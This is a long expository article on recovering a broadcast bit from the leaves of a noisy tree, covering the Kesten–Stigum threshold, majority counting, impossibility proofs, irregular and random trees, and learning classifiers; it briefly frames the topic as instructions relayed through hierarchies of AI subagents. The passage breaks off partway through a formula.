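# Recovering a Broadcast Bit from the Leaves of a Noisy Tree: The Kesten–Stigum Threshold and What It Implies for Hierarchies of AI Agents

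## The problem: one bit copied down a noisy tree

Broadcasting on a tree is a problem in probability theory about how well a message survives repeated, imperfect copying. A single bit starts at the top of a branching network. Each node passes a copy of its bit to several nodes below it, and each copy has some chance of being flipped. An observer who sees only the full bottom row has to guess the bit at the top. The reconstruction problem is whether the observer can still do better than a coin toss when the tree is very deep.

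For a yes/no message with symmetric errors, the answer is a sharp threshold. It is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold after Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum, whose 1966 work on branching processes contains half of the result. Physicists met the same problem in models of magnets, and biologists met it in the study of inherited traits. It also arises when one AI agent passes an instruction to several subagents, each of which passes it on to more. Every restatement can distort the instruction, and anyone who sees only the lowest layer's work has to infer from it what the top agent asked for.

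### The model

The model is a rooted tree in which every node above the last level has d children, where d is called the branching number. The root has dⁿ descendants at depth n, meaning n edges from the root, and the nodes at the last level are the leaves. A fair coin toss sets the root's bit to +1 or −1. Each child then takes its parent's value with probability 1 − ε and the opposite value with probability ε. The flip probability ε is between 0 and 1/2 and is the same on every edge, and flips on different edges are independent. The observer knows d and ε and reads every leaf without error, but sees no other bits.

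Most of the formulas become simpler with the edge reliability λ = 1 − 2ε, which is the correlation between a parent's bit and its child's. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for pure noise. *Broadcasting on trees and the Ising model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) describes the same process with λ as the probability that an edge transmits the bit perfectly. Otherwise, an independent fair coin toss sets the child's bit. The toss disagrees with the parent half the time, so the bit is reversed with probability (1 − λ)/2 = ε, as before.

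### One path against many leaves

A leaf at depth n is connected to the root only if all n edges on its path transmit, which happens with probability λⁿ. This is also the correlation between the leaf and the root. With ε = 0.1, so that λ = 0.8, the correlation is about 0.012 at depth 20, and guessing the root from one such leaf succeeds about 50.6% of the time. The correlation decays with depth for every noisy channel of this sort. But a binary tree of depth 20 has more than a million leaves, and Mossel (2004), in *Survey*, an overview of the field, gives this duplication as the reason the whole level may hold significant information about the root even though each node holds almost none.

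One way to compare the growth in leaves with the decay along each path is to count the unbroken lines, meaning the paths on which every edge transmits. Their expected number is (dλ)ⁿ. If dλ is at most 1 (and copying is not perfect), the unbroken lines die out, so at great depth nothing links any leaf to the root and reconstruction is impossible. If dλ exceeds 1, there is a positive chance that unbroken lines reach some leaves however deep the tree goes, and those leaves hold exact copies of the root's bit. This alone does not guarantee that the observer can recover the bit.

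The conclusion fails because the observer cannot tell which leaves those are. Take a binary tree with ε = 0.2, so that λ = 0.6 and dλ = 1.2. At depth 20 the expected number of unbroken lines is about 38, among 1,048,576 leaves. The other leaves hold values unrelated to the root. If those values were independent coin tosses, the majority would typically exceed the minority by about a thousand, in either direction, and 38 leaves holding the root's value would make no visible difference. They are not independent, since leaves with a recent common ancestor tend to agree, and this makes the gap even larger.

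For an observer who only counts leaf values, (dλ)ⁿ has to keep pace with the square root of dⁿ, which requires dλ² to be at least 1. This argument is rough and covers only one crude method. Counting ignores the leaves' positions, and a block of agreeing cousins is different evidence from the same number of agreeing leaves scattered over the tree. An observer who also used the positions might succeed at noise levels where counting fails. This does happen for messages with many possible values, but for a single symmetric bit it took decades to rule out.

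### What counts as reconstruction

The best possible observer computes the probability p that the root was +1 given all the leaves, and guesses the more likely value. The observer's advantage Δ is the probability that this guess is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so the guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Δ equals the average of |2p − 1| over the possible leaf values, weighted by their probabilities. Reconstruction is possible if Δ stays above some fixed positive number at every depth, and impossible if Δ shrinks to 0 as the depth grows.

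This standard requires only a lasting advantage over chance, and near-certainty is impossible anyway. On a binary tree, even an observer who could read the root's two children directly would err with probability ε, because the children may both be wrong, or they may disagree and leave the observer to guess at random. Reading deeper levels instead cannot reduce this error, so with ε = 0.1 the observer is wrong at least one time in ten at any depth.

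Many papers define reconstruction through mutual information instead, the average amount by which seeing the leaves reduces uncertainty about the root. It is zero exactly when leaves and root are independent. The two definitions agree, and the reason is visible in p. If p is nearly always close to 1/2, the observer has learned next to nothing and also guesses no better than chance. If p departs from 1/2 by a fixed amount with a probability that does not vanish, the observer has both an edge and some information. In numbers, with I for the mutual information measured in natural logarithms,

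Δ²/2 ≤ I ≤ Δ,

so neither quantity can vanish without the other. (Evans and colleagues dropped the factor 1/2 at one point, and Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality*, restored it; the slip affects constants and leaves the threshold where it was.) Mossel lists eight equivalent formulations in all. According to one of them the root's coin need not even be fair, provided that both values have some chance of occurring.

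Information about the root cannot increase as the tree gets deeper. Level n + 1 comes from level n by adding fresh noise, with no further reference to the root, so anyone who holds the values at level n could simulate level n + 1 by tossing the coins for the new edges. An observer at level n can therefore learn at least as much about the root as an observer at level n + 1. This is the data-processing inequality. *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition* (Mézard and Montanari, 2005) uses its consequence that the information and a quantity closely related to the advantage never increase with depth, so each settles to a limit. The extra leaves at each level can slow the loss of information but cannot reverse it. The remaining question is whether the limit is zero or positive.

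### The threshold

On the regular tree, where every node has d children, with flip probability ε strictly between 0 and 1/2:

**Reconstruction is possible if dλ² > 1, and impossible if dλ² ≤ 1.**

When dλ² > 1, a majority count of the leaves does better than guessing by a margin that persists however deep the tree is, but when dλ² ≤ 1 no method can do this, whatever its computing power. Solving dλ² = 1 for the flip probability gives the critical value ε = (1 − 1/√d)/2, below which reconstruction is possible. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the flip probability (1 − 1/d)/2, at and above which unbroken lines to the root die out.

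| Children per node (d) | Critical reliability, 1/√d | Critical flip probability, (1 − 1/√d)/2 | Unbroken lines die out from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.146 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.211 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.276 | 0.400 |
| 9 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.444 |

The region between the last two columns is odd. On a binary tree with ε between 0.146 and 0.25, the leaves may well include exact copies of the root's bit at any depth, but no observer can use them.

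A tree with more children per node can tolerate more noise, but the number of children needed grows as 1/λ², so halving the reliability λ of each edge requires four times as many. If copies are right only 55% of the time, so that λ = 0.1, each node needs more than 100 children.

The theorem covers only whether any information about the root survives as the depth goes to infinity, not how much. A shallow tree keeps some information about its root at any ε below 1/2, on either side of the threshold. Even where information survives at infinite depth, little of it remains near the threshold. For the binary tree, when the flip probability is a small amount τ below the critical value, the bounds of Gu and colleagues put the surviving information between about 8.2τ and 14.2τ bits, and they conjecture that the lower figure is exact. At ε = 0.136, about 0.01 below the critical value, that is roughly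 a tenth of a bit.

Real trees are seldom regular. Evans and colleagues proved the same threshold for an arbitrary infinite tree, with d replaced by the tree's branching number, an average growth rate. If edges are deleted at random, each kept with probability p, infinite connected pieces begin to appear at some critical value of p. The branching number is one over that value, and for the regular tree it is d. Exactly at the threshold, the bit may be recoverable in one irregular tree but not in another with the same branching number.

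### Where the result came from

Several fields worked on this problem separately for a long time, according to the history given by Evans and colleagues. Kesten and Stigum studied populations with several types of members, and their 1966 limit theorems imply that the number of each type in a late generation still depends on the first ancestor's type when dλ² > 1. In physics, the process is the Ising model of magnetism on a tree, in which atoms carry spins of +1 or −1, neighbouring spins tend to agree, and ε rises with temperature. Reconstruction is possible exactly when the state with no boundary conditions is a mixture of other states rather than pure. Frank Spitzer claimed in 1975 that this state is pure at every temperature, but T. Kamae's counterexample appeared in 1977. *A branching process showing a phase transition* (Moore and Snell, 1979) connected the physics to the branching-process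 theorems but left open the range in which λ lies between 1/d and 1/√d, the odd region of the table. Pavel Bleher published a proof for that range in 1990, but correspondence with Hans-Otto Georgii revealed a missing factor in its main formula, and the first repair worked only up to d = 6. *On the purity of the limiting Gibbs state for the Ising model* (Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov, 1995) settled the question for every d, including the case dλ² = 1, and *On the extremality of the disordered state for the Ising model* (Ioffe, 1996) gave a simpler proof. Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman published the extension to general trees in 2000. In genetics, the bit stood for a trait and the flips for mutations, and biologists wanted to infer the trait of an ancestor at the root from its living descendants.

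Researchers still use this model. Gu (2026), in *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet*, starts from the binary result, studies trees in which siblings receive their values jointly in groups, and finds the exact threshold for groups of two and three. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (2026) uses broadcast trees to generate training data for a linear classifier, which must learn from a finite number of examples to predict the root from the leaves.

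## Counting the leaves: why it works above the threshold

Global majority, the simplest way to guess the root, adds up all the leaf values and takes the sign of the total. It beats random guessing at every depth when dλ² > 1, and the proof needs only the mean of the total and the mean of its square. The steps below follow Mossel's short proof.

### The mean and the spread of the leaf sum

Let S be the sum of the leaf values at depth n, and suppose that the root is +1. A single leaf then has average value λⁿ, its correlation with the root. There are dⁿ leaves, which gives

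E[S] = dⁿ · λⁿ = (dλ)ⁿ.

If the root is −1, the mean is −(dλ)ⁿ. When dλ > 1, the two means move apart as the tree gets deeper, but the random spread of S around each mean also grows. Majority works only if the spread does not outgrow the mean.

We measure the spread by expanding S² into a sum over all ordered pairs of leaves, where each pair contributes the product of its two values. The product is +1 if the leaves agree and −1 if they differ. Its average depends only on the path between them, which runs up to their last common ancestor and down again. If that ancestor is j levels above the leaves, the path has 2j edges and the average product is λ²ʲ, whichever value the root has.

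It remains to count the pairs. A given leaf has an ancestor j levels up, with dʲ leaves below it. Of these, dʲ⁻¹ share a closer ancestor with the given leaf, which leaves dʲ − dʲ⁻¹ partners at exactly this distance. Each leaf also pairs with itself and contributes 1. Adding everything up,

E[S²] = dⁿ · [1 + (1 − 1/d) · (r + r² + … + rⁿ)], where r = dλ².

Each step up the tree multiplies the number of a leaf's partners by d and its average agreement with each of them by λ², so it multiplies their total agreement by r = dλ². The threshold is at r = 1 because distant relatives together matter more than close ones only when r is above 1.

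If r > 1, the last power dominates. The bracket is then roughly a constant times rⁿ, so E[S²] is a constant times dⁿ · (dλ²)ⁿ = (dλ)²ⁿ, the square of the mean. The mean and the spread therefore grow at the same rate. If r < 1, the powers add up to a bounded number, so E[S²] is a constant times dⁿ and the spread grows like the square root of the number of leaves, as it would for independent coin tosses. The mean divided by the spread then shrinks like r to the power n/2. If r = 1, every level adds the same amount and E[S²] divided by the squared mean equals 1 + (1 − 1/d)n, so the mean divided by the spread still shrinks, but very slowly.

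The table shows both cases for d = 3, where the critical flip probability is 0.211. "Spread" means the standard deviation of S for a fixed root value.

| Depth | Mean of S, ε = 0.1 | Spread | Mean ÷ spread | Mean of S, ε = 0.25 | Spread | Mean ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 49 | 1.63 | 7.6 | 24 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 6,340 | 3,963 | 1.60 | 58 | 409 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 40.2 million | 25.1 million | 1.60 | 3,325 | 102,000 | 0.03 |

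At ε = 0.25 the mean still grows without limit as the tree gets deeper. At depth 20, leaves that match the root outnumber those that don't by more than 3,000 on average, but random fluctuations in that difference are typically thirty times larger.

On trees of realistic depth, the change at the threshold is gradual. For binary trees of depth n, *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* calculates that the transition extends roughly 1/(4√2 · n) on either side of the critical flip probability. This is about 0.013 at depth 14, where the tree has 16,384 leaves, so a simulation at ε = 0.15 would look similar to one at ε = 0.14.

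### From two averages to an error rate

A mean that stays 1.6 standard deviations from zero suggests that S usually has the right sign. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality turns this into a guarantee without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. It states that a quantity with mean m > 0 and variance V is zero or negative with probability at most V/(V + m²). Here V + m² is E[S²], so majority errs with probability at most 1 − m²/E[S²]. As the depth grows, the ratio m²/E[S²] falls towards

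(dλ² − 1) / ((d − 1)λ²).

For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, we have λ² = 0.64 and dλ² = 1.92, and the limit is 0.92/1.28, or about 0.72. A majority vote of the leaves is therefore wrong less than about 28% of the time at every depth, while a single leaf at depth 10 is wrong about 45% of the time.

Results of Evans and colleagues cut the 28% bound in half. Let g be the average value of the root given the total S. The best guess from S alone has an advantage over chance equal to the average of |g|, which is at least the average of g² because |g| never exceeds 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of g² is at least m²/E[S²]. So the advantage is at least 0.72, and the error is at most (1 − 0.72)/2, or 14%.

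The 14% bound is for the best possible rule for guessing the root from S. Evans and colleagues proved by induction on the depth that, on trees where all nodes at the same level have equally many children, a positive total such as S = 7 is never more likely under a root of −1 than under a root of +1. This means the best rule is to take the sign of S, so the bound applies to majority itself. No rule that uses the leaves can beat one that reads the root's three children directly, and at least two of those are wrong with probability 0.028. Majority's error is therefore between 2.8% and 14%, however deep the tree.

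Counting is still not the best way to use the leaves. Even on a regular tree, as Evans and colleagues point out, the count can favour one root value while the full pattern favours the other. Suppose d = 3, the depth is 2, and the three groups of siblings are (+, +, +), (+, −, −) and (+, −, −). Five of the nine leaves are +, so majority guesses +1. But a root of −1 can produce this pattern with three flips, one on the edge above the first group and one on the edge to the + leaf in each of the others, whereas a root of +1 needs at least four. At ε = 0.1 the root is −1 with probability 0.70. Such cases make majority somewhat worse than the optimal rule above the threshold, but they do not change where it starts to work.

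### Why so many leaves are worth so little

The tree with d = 3 has 59,049 leaves at depth 10. If each leaf had the same weak correlation with the root, 0.107, but made its errors independently of the others, the mean of S would still be 6,340, but its standard deviation would be only about 240. The mean would then be 26 standard deviations from zero, and majority would practically never fail. On the actual tree, the mean is 1.6 standard deviations from zero, which is the ratio that about 220 independent leaves would give.

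The leaves are worth less because they share ancestors, so they share errors. A flip on an edge just below the root reverses the message for a third of all the leaves at once, and no number of leaves further down can average it away. The variance of S splits neatly by level. Relative to the squared mean, the flips on edges at level k contribute

(1 − λ²) / (dλ²)ᵏ.

With d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the noise contributions are 0.19 at level 1, 0.10 at level 2 and 0.05 at level 3, and the total over all levels is 0.39. Nearly half of the noise comes from the three edges at the top. The contributions shrink with depth, so the error levels off below one half. Below the threshold, the contributions grow with k, and the flips on the lowest edges overwhelm everything above them.

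*Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* shows that, for the binary tree, a normal approximation misses the effect of these early flips. At ε = 0.01, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the leaf sum would put majority's error below one in a million, but every observer of the tree errs at least one time in a hundred.

When dλ² < 1, the Kesten–Stigum theorem shows that the count, divided by the square root of the number of leaves, converges to a random quantity independent of the root. Mossel notes that, despite this convergence, the count might still reveal the root through some fine detail, such as being an even number more often for one root value than for the other. He and Yuval Peres ruled this out with a sharper version of the central limit theorem that controls the probability of each exact count. So the count carries no lasting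 information about the root below the threshold. Whether the positions of the leaves carry any is a separate and harder question.

### Irregular trees

On an irregular tree, the branching number takes the place of d. If the levels alternate between two and three children per node, the level size grows by a factor of 6 every two levels. The branching number of this tree is the average growth factor per level, √6 or about 2.45, which puts the critical flip probability at 0.18.

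But the growth rate can be very misleading. *Some Highlights*, the opening chapter of a textbook on random processes on trees and networks, describes a tree with exactly 2ⁿ nodes at level n, as in the binary tree. When each level is drawn as a row, nodes in the left half have one child each and nodes in the right half have three. For every node except those on the far right edge, there is a level below which all its descendants have a single child, so they form long paths that never branch. The number of leaves still doubles with each level, but almost all of them are at the ends of such paths, and a bit decays along a path with nothing to offset the loss.

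The branching number avoids this mistake. It can be defined by deleting edges at random or, equivalently, by measuring flow through the tree instead of its size. If the edges are pipes, with water entering at the root, and a pipe at level k carries at most x⁻ᵏ units, then some water can flow down forever when x is small, and none can when x is large. The branching number is the value of x at which the flow stops. It is d for the regular tree and √6 for the alternating one, but only 1 for the lopsided tree, because for any x above 1 the capacity along each string shrinks toward zero. By the general threshold of Evans and colleagues, the root of the lopsided tree is therefore unrecoverable at great depth for any positive flip probability, even 0.001. If each node's number of children is drawn independently at random with a mean above 1, the branching number is that mean, as long as the tree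 does not die out.

Plain majority is not the right rule on an irregular tree either, because it gives too much weight to crowded branches whose leaves share most of their errors. Evans and colleagues replaced it by a weighted count. Give each leaf a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and divide each leaf's value by λ to the power of its depth. The division cancels the decay along the path, so the weighted sum has a mean exactly equal to the root's value. Its second moment is

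1 + the sum over all edges of R(e) · w(e)²,

where w(e) is the total weight of the leaves below edge e, and R(e) = (1 − λ²)/λ²ᵏ for an edge at level k.

If each edge is a resistor with resistance R(e) and carries current w(e), the sum over edges is the power that the network dissipates. A unit of current flowing from the root to the leaves divides among the edges in the way that minimizes this power, and the minimum is the effective resistance R between the root and the leaves. The best weight for each leaf is therefore the current that arrives there. With these weights, the observer's advantage is at least 1/(1 + R).

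Suppose the root has two children, one with a single leaf below it and the other with nine, and ε = 0.1. Plain majority gives the lone leaf a tenth of the total weight. Weighting the leaves by electrical current gives it 31%, about four times as much as each of the other nine, because those nine all depend on one parent. This lowers the variance of the estimate from 0.55 to 0.45. On a regular tree the current splits evenly, so the rule reduces to global majority, and for d = 3 the effective resistance is the 0.39 computed above.

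When λ² times the branching number exceeds 1, the effective resistance stays bounded however deep the tree is, which proves that reconstruction is possible. Exactly at the threshold, trees with the same branching number can have different resistances, and so differ in whether reconstruction is possible. In the binary tree at λ² = 1/2, every level adds a resistance of 1/2, so the total is infinite. A tree that branches evenly but has about n² · 2ⁿ nodes at level n also has branching number 2. Its level n adds only about 1/(2n²), so the total is finite and reconstruction is possible even at the critical noise level. Robin Pemantle and Yuval Peres proved that finite resistance is also necessary for reconstruction at this noise level.

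### Majority on trees that grow at random

In some networks the tree is random and its root is unknown. *Broadcasting on Random Recursive Trees* (Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version of the problem for this setting. Nodes arrive one at a time, and each attaches to an existing node chosen uniformly at random and copies that node's bit, flipping it with probability ε. The observer sees the shape of the tree and every node's bit, not only the leaves' bits.

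Every rule has error at least ε/2. Once the order of arrival is hidden, the first and second nodes can't be told apart. Their bits differ with probability ε, and when they do, any rule is wrong half the time.

As on the regular tree, whether majority works depends on how fast the expected imbalance between the two values grows compared with its random spread. When the tree has N nodes, the next arrival multiplies the expected imbalance by 1 + λ/N, so the imbalance grows like N to the power λ. The random spread grows at least like the square root of N. Majority should then beat guessing only if λ > 1/2, or ε < 1/4, as Addario-Berry and colleagues proved for flip probabilities up to 1/2. They also showed that majority's error is at most a constant times ε, but their proofs relied on a close analysis of each type of tree.

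Kardas, Shneer and Wachtel (2026), in *Broadcasting on Random Trees*, found a simpler argument that covers a family of growth rules. The family includes preferential attachment, in which nodes that already have many children attract more, and trees with a cap on the number of children. They rescale the imbalance at each step to make it a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The variance of the rescaled imbalance converges to a limit that they calculate exactly, and Chebyshev's inequality turns this limit into an error bound, much as in the proof for the leaf sum. For uniform attachment they obtain an error of at most 8ε for every ε, and at most 7.25ε when ε is below 1/8. Their sharper formula is approximately 4ε for very small ε.

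These constants matter because guessing already achieves an error of one half, so a bound must be lower than that to be useful. By the sharper formula, majority is wrong at most 4.1% of the time at ε = 0.01. From about ε = 0.09 the bound exceeds one half, although majority is known to beat guessing up to ε = 0.25. The contribution is mainly the method and its generality, and the true error in the middle range remains unclear.

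On the regular tree, majority has the same threshold as the best possible rule. On these random trees, majority stops working at ε = 1/4, but better rules still work beyond that point. Addario-Berry and colleagues studied the bit of the centroid, a node whose removal leaves no piece with more than half of the nodes. The centroid tends to lie near the root. As a guess of the root's bit, its bit is wrong with probability at most ε in the limit of large trees, and at most about 0.34 for any ε up to 1/2. Even if only the leaves' bits are visible, the bit of a leaf close to the centroid does better than chance for every ε < 1/2. Some leaves of a random recursive tree are only a few edges from the root, so their copies of the message have crossed few noisy edges. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is about trees in which every visible node is far from the root.

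### Learning to count from examples

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows the right weights. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* examines how many examples are needed to learn them. For a binary tree with N leaves, a linear classifier assigns a weight to each leaf, adds up the weighted values and takes the sign. It is trained by logistic regression on P example trees, each labelled with its root's value, with a penalty on large weights.

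With unlimited examples, the classifier ends up with equal weights, which makes it a majority vote. Swapping the two subtrees below any node leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and repeated swaps can move any leaf to any other leaf's position, so no leaf should get more weight than another.

The number of examples needed to do better than chance depends on the noise. Between ε = 0.080 and the threshold at 0.146, it grows like N^ω, where N is the number of leaves and ω = 1 − 2 log₂(2λ²) rises from 0 to 1 across this range. At ε = 0.12, ω is about 0.58, so doubling the number of leaves requires about 1.5 times as many examples. Below ε = 0.080, a single example is enough at any depth.

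The change at 0.080 is the Kesten–Stigum threshold for a different tree. Suppose the classifier has seen one example and uses that example's leaves as its weights. To classify a new tree, it multiplies the two trees leaf by leaf and sums the products. The product of two independent broadcast trees is itself a broadcast tree, with edge reliability λ² instead of λ. Its leaf sum is informative when 2λ⁴ > 1, which means ε < 0.080. Above that noise level, one example is almost useless on a deep tree, and the classifier has to average over many.

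Once the number of training examples is comparable to the number of leaves, the classifier starts to fit accidental patterns in the training trees. Its error rises to a peak before falling back to the level of majority vote, an effect known as double descent. A stronger penalty on large weights flattens the peak. In the limit of great depth, the theory predicts that the error stays at the level of majority vote over a wide range of training set sizes before the peak. In simulations at depths 8 to 16, the error reached a minimum in that range but stayed above that level.

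These predictions are not fully proved. The theory treats every feature of the leaves other than their total as bell-shaped noise independent of the total, and it relies on the replica method, a technique from physics without a general mathematical justification. Its predicted error rates still closely matched those of simulated classifiers on trees of depth 6 to 14, on both sides of the threshold. The same paper compares majority with belief propagation, the exact Bayesian rule, which uses the positions of the leaves as well as their values. On the binary tree, the gap between the two rules is small at every noise level.

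## Why no method works below the threshold

Counting fails below the threshold, but an observer can also use the positions of the leaves. Some leaf patterns are strong evidence even when dλ² < 1. Take d = 3 and ε = 0.25, so that λ = 0.5 and dλ² = 0.75. If every leaf were +1, Bayes' rule would put the probability that the root is +1 at about 95%, however deep the tree. Evans and colleagues cite Russell Lyons's general result that a row of +1 leaves keeps its influence on the root at any depth as long as dλ > 1. But the broadcast process almost never produces such a row. A proof of impossibility has to show that the patterns that do occur leave the observer close to 50:50 on average.

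One way to show that no method works is to compare two probability distributions over leaf patterns, one for a root of +1 and one for a root of −1. The best observer's advantage Δ equals the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum, over all patterns, of the absolute difference in probability. If this distance shrinks to zero as the depth grows, so does the advantage of every method. But total variation is hard to track from level to level, because the distance for several independent subtrees together is not a simple function of the distances for each. *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation* (Jain, Koehler and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that uses a more convenient measure.

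### A divergence that shrinks at every level

The symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

J(P, Q) = the sum over all patterns of (p − q) · ln(p/q),

where p and q are the pattern's probabilities under P and Q. Each term multiplies how much more often the pattern occurs under P by how strongly it favours P as evidence. J is zero only if the distributions are identical. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, Δ² is at most J/4, so if J goes to zero, the advantage does too.

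Consider one child of the root and the leaves below it. Let P be the distribution of those leaves when the child is +1, and Q when it is −1. If the root is +1, the child is +1 with probability 1 − ε, so the leaves follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. If the root is −1, they follow εP + (1 − ε)Q. For any one pattern, write p = s + t and q = s − t. Mixing keeps the average s and multiplies the difference t by λ, so the two probabilities become s + λt and s − λt. With u = t/s, the pattern's contribution to J is

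- before the edge: 4s · (u² + u⁴/3 + u⁶/5 + …)
- after the edge: 4s · (λ²u² + λ⁴u⁴/3 + λ⁶u⁶/5 + …)

Every term shrinks by at least the factor λ², so J does as well.

The proof depends on the factor being λ² rather than λ. The usual convexity argument gives only λ, as Jain and colleagues point out, and that would prove impossibility only for dλ < 1, where the unbroken lines to the root die out anyway. The second factor of λ appears because noise has two effects on the evidence. It makes a pattern that favours +1 less specific to +1, and it reduces the confidence that seeing the pattern justifies.

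Once the root's value is fixed, its d subtrees are independent. The probability of a full leaf pattern is then a product over the subtrees, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergences add up. Going one level deeper therefore multiplies J by at most dλ²:

J at depth n ≤ (dλ²)ⁿ⁻¹ · J at depth 1.

If dλ² < 1, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the advantage. The argument doesn't depend on how the observer reads the leaves, so it covers every method, however much computation it uses. If messages going back up the tree are also noisy, each level shrinks J further and the condition for success becomes stricter.

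For d = 3 and ε = 0.25, J is about 3.3 at depth 1 and at most 0.25 at depth 10. The best possible guess is therefore right at most 62% of the time at depth 10, and at most 50.7% of the time at depth 30.

### Joint information is at most the sum

Evans and colleagues had proved the converse earlier with an inequality about mutual information. The information that all the leaves together hold about the root is at most the sum of what each leaf holds alone. A single leaf at depth n has correlation λⁿ with the root and holds at most λ²ⁿ bits, so on the regular tree

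information in all leaves ≤ dⁿ · λ²ⁿ = (dλ²)ⁿ bits.

In the example, a leaf at depth 10 holds less than a millionth of a bit of information about the root. The 59,049 leaves together hold at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056 bits.

The inequality is surprising because it fails for dependent observations in general. For example, if X records whether two fair coin tosses match, neither toss alone carries any information about X, but together they determine it. The inequality would be a standard result if the leaves were independent given the root. But leaves with a common ancestor below the root stay dependent even when the root's value is known, so some pattern of agreement among them might have encoded the root's bit as the two tosses encode X.

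Evans and colleagues rule out recovery below the threshold by comparing the tree with a "stringy tree", in which each leaf's path to the root has the same length and flip probability per edge as before but shares no edges with the other paths. They show that anyone who has the stringy tree's leaf values can convert them, without knowing the root bit, into values with exactly the same distribution as the original tree's leaves.

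In the smallest case, the root has one child, which has two leaves, and ε = 0.25 on all three edges. Each leaf has correlation 0.25 with the root, and the leaves have correlation 0.25 with each other. In the stringy version, each leaf has its own copy of the top edge. The correlations with the root are unchanged, but the path between the leaves now has four edges, so their correlation with each other drops to 0.0625. We can restore it by replacing the second leaf by a copy of the first with probability 0.2. The second leaf's correlation with the root stays at 0.25, because both leaves have that correlation. The correlation between the leaves becomes 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. For three symmetric bits, the pairwise correlations determine the joint distribution, so this matches the original tree exactly.

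The same step works on groups of leaves in a larger tree, because once the observer knows a group's pattern up to a reversal of all its signs, only one noisy bit remains. Repeating the step at every branching point separates all the paths. By the data-processing inequality, the original leaves hold no more information about the root than the stringy ones. The stringy leaves are independent given the root, so their combined information is at most the sum of what each holds alone. In this argument, sharing an ancestor has the same effect as replacing some independent evidence with duplicates.

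The bound also holds for any set of nodes that cuts the root off from the leaves, with the sum running over the nodes in the cut, which extends it to irregular trees. The lopsided tree from the previous section has 2ⁿ nodes at level n but a branching number of 1. Its sum over a whole level grows with n whenever λ² > 1/2, but a cut that crosses different branches at different depths can make the sum arbitrarily small for any positive flip probability.

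In the early 1990s, Evans and Schulman had already proved a similar inequality for circuits built from unreliable logic gates. It implied the converse at every noise level except the critical one, but according to Evans and colleagues, nobody noticed the connection at the time.

### The borderline case

When dλ² = 1, neither bound rules out reconstruction. The divergence bound allows J to keep its depth-1 value at every depth, and the sum of information comes to one bit, the most the leaves could reveal about the root. Reconstruction on the regular tree is still impossible, but the proof has to use slack in the earlier steps. J shrinks by a factor of almost exactly λ² only when the leaves reveal very little, and it shrinks more when they reveal a lot.

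Gu and colleagues turn this slack into a simple recursion. Replace the leaves below a child with a more helpful source, which reveals the child's bit exactly with probability s and otherwise reveals nothing. With a suitable s, this source is at least as informative as the leaves. Seen from the parent, through a noisy edge, it is in turn no better than a source that reveals the parent's own bit with probability λ²s. The parent has d such sources and learns nothing only if all of them fail. Starting from s = 1 at the leaves, each level up replaces s by

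1 − (1 − λ²s)ᵈ.

If dλ² ≤ 1 and copying is noisy, this is smaller than s for every positive s, so s falls to zero, including at the threshold. Jain and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the binary tree using a different recursion. They show that the limiting average of (2p − 1)², where p is the observer's probability that the root is +1, is either zero or at most 4 − 2/λ², which is zero at the threshold.

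The recursion also gives the probability that at least one unbroken line reaches the leaves when each edge transmits with probability λ² instead of λ. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) proves a bound of this kind for noisy networks in general, not only trees. This bound is tighter than the sum over leaves because it uses the probability that any line survives rather than the expected number of surviving lines. The table gives both bounds for d = 3 and ε = 0.25, along with the lower bound on information that follows from the effective resistance in the previous section.

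| Depth | Leaves | Upper bound from the sum (bits) | Upper bound from surviving lines (bits) | Lower bound from resistance (bits) | Best guess is right at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.068 | 68% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 58% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.0032 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 52% |

At depth 10, a majority count is right about 56% of the time (by a normal approximation), so even the best rule can do only about two percentage points better.

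Below the threshold, the upper and lower bounds on the leaves' information about the root both eventually shrink by a factor of dλ² per level, so the information decays at that rate. At the threshold, the decay is much slower. On the binary tree, the recursion gives at most 4/(n + 4) bits at depth n, and the resistance bound gives at least 1.44/(n + 2) bits. At depth 100, the leaves still hold between 0.014 and 0.039 bits.

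Just below the threshold, the information decays slowly at first and geometrically later. If the flip probability of a binary tree exceeds the critical value by a small amount τ, then dλ² is about 1 − 5.7τ, and the information eventually halves about every 0.12/τ levels, which is 12 levels for τ = 0.01 and about 120 for τ = 0.001. A tree with a few dozen levels is too shallow to show the difference between τ = 0.001 and the threshold itself.

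### The exact criterion for irregular trees

The weighted count from the previous section works whenever the effective resistance is finite. Pemantle and Peres (2010), in *The Critical Ising Model on Trees, Concave Recursions and Nonlinear Capacity*, proved that no method works when it is infinite. They followed the logarithm of the odds that a node is +1, given the leaves below it. Let m be the average of this quantity when the node really is +1. It equals exactly half of the divergence J from the first proof. Pemantle and Peres showed that

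m at a node ≤ the sum over its children of λ²m / (1 + κm),

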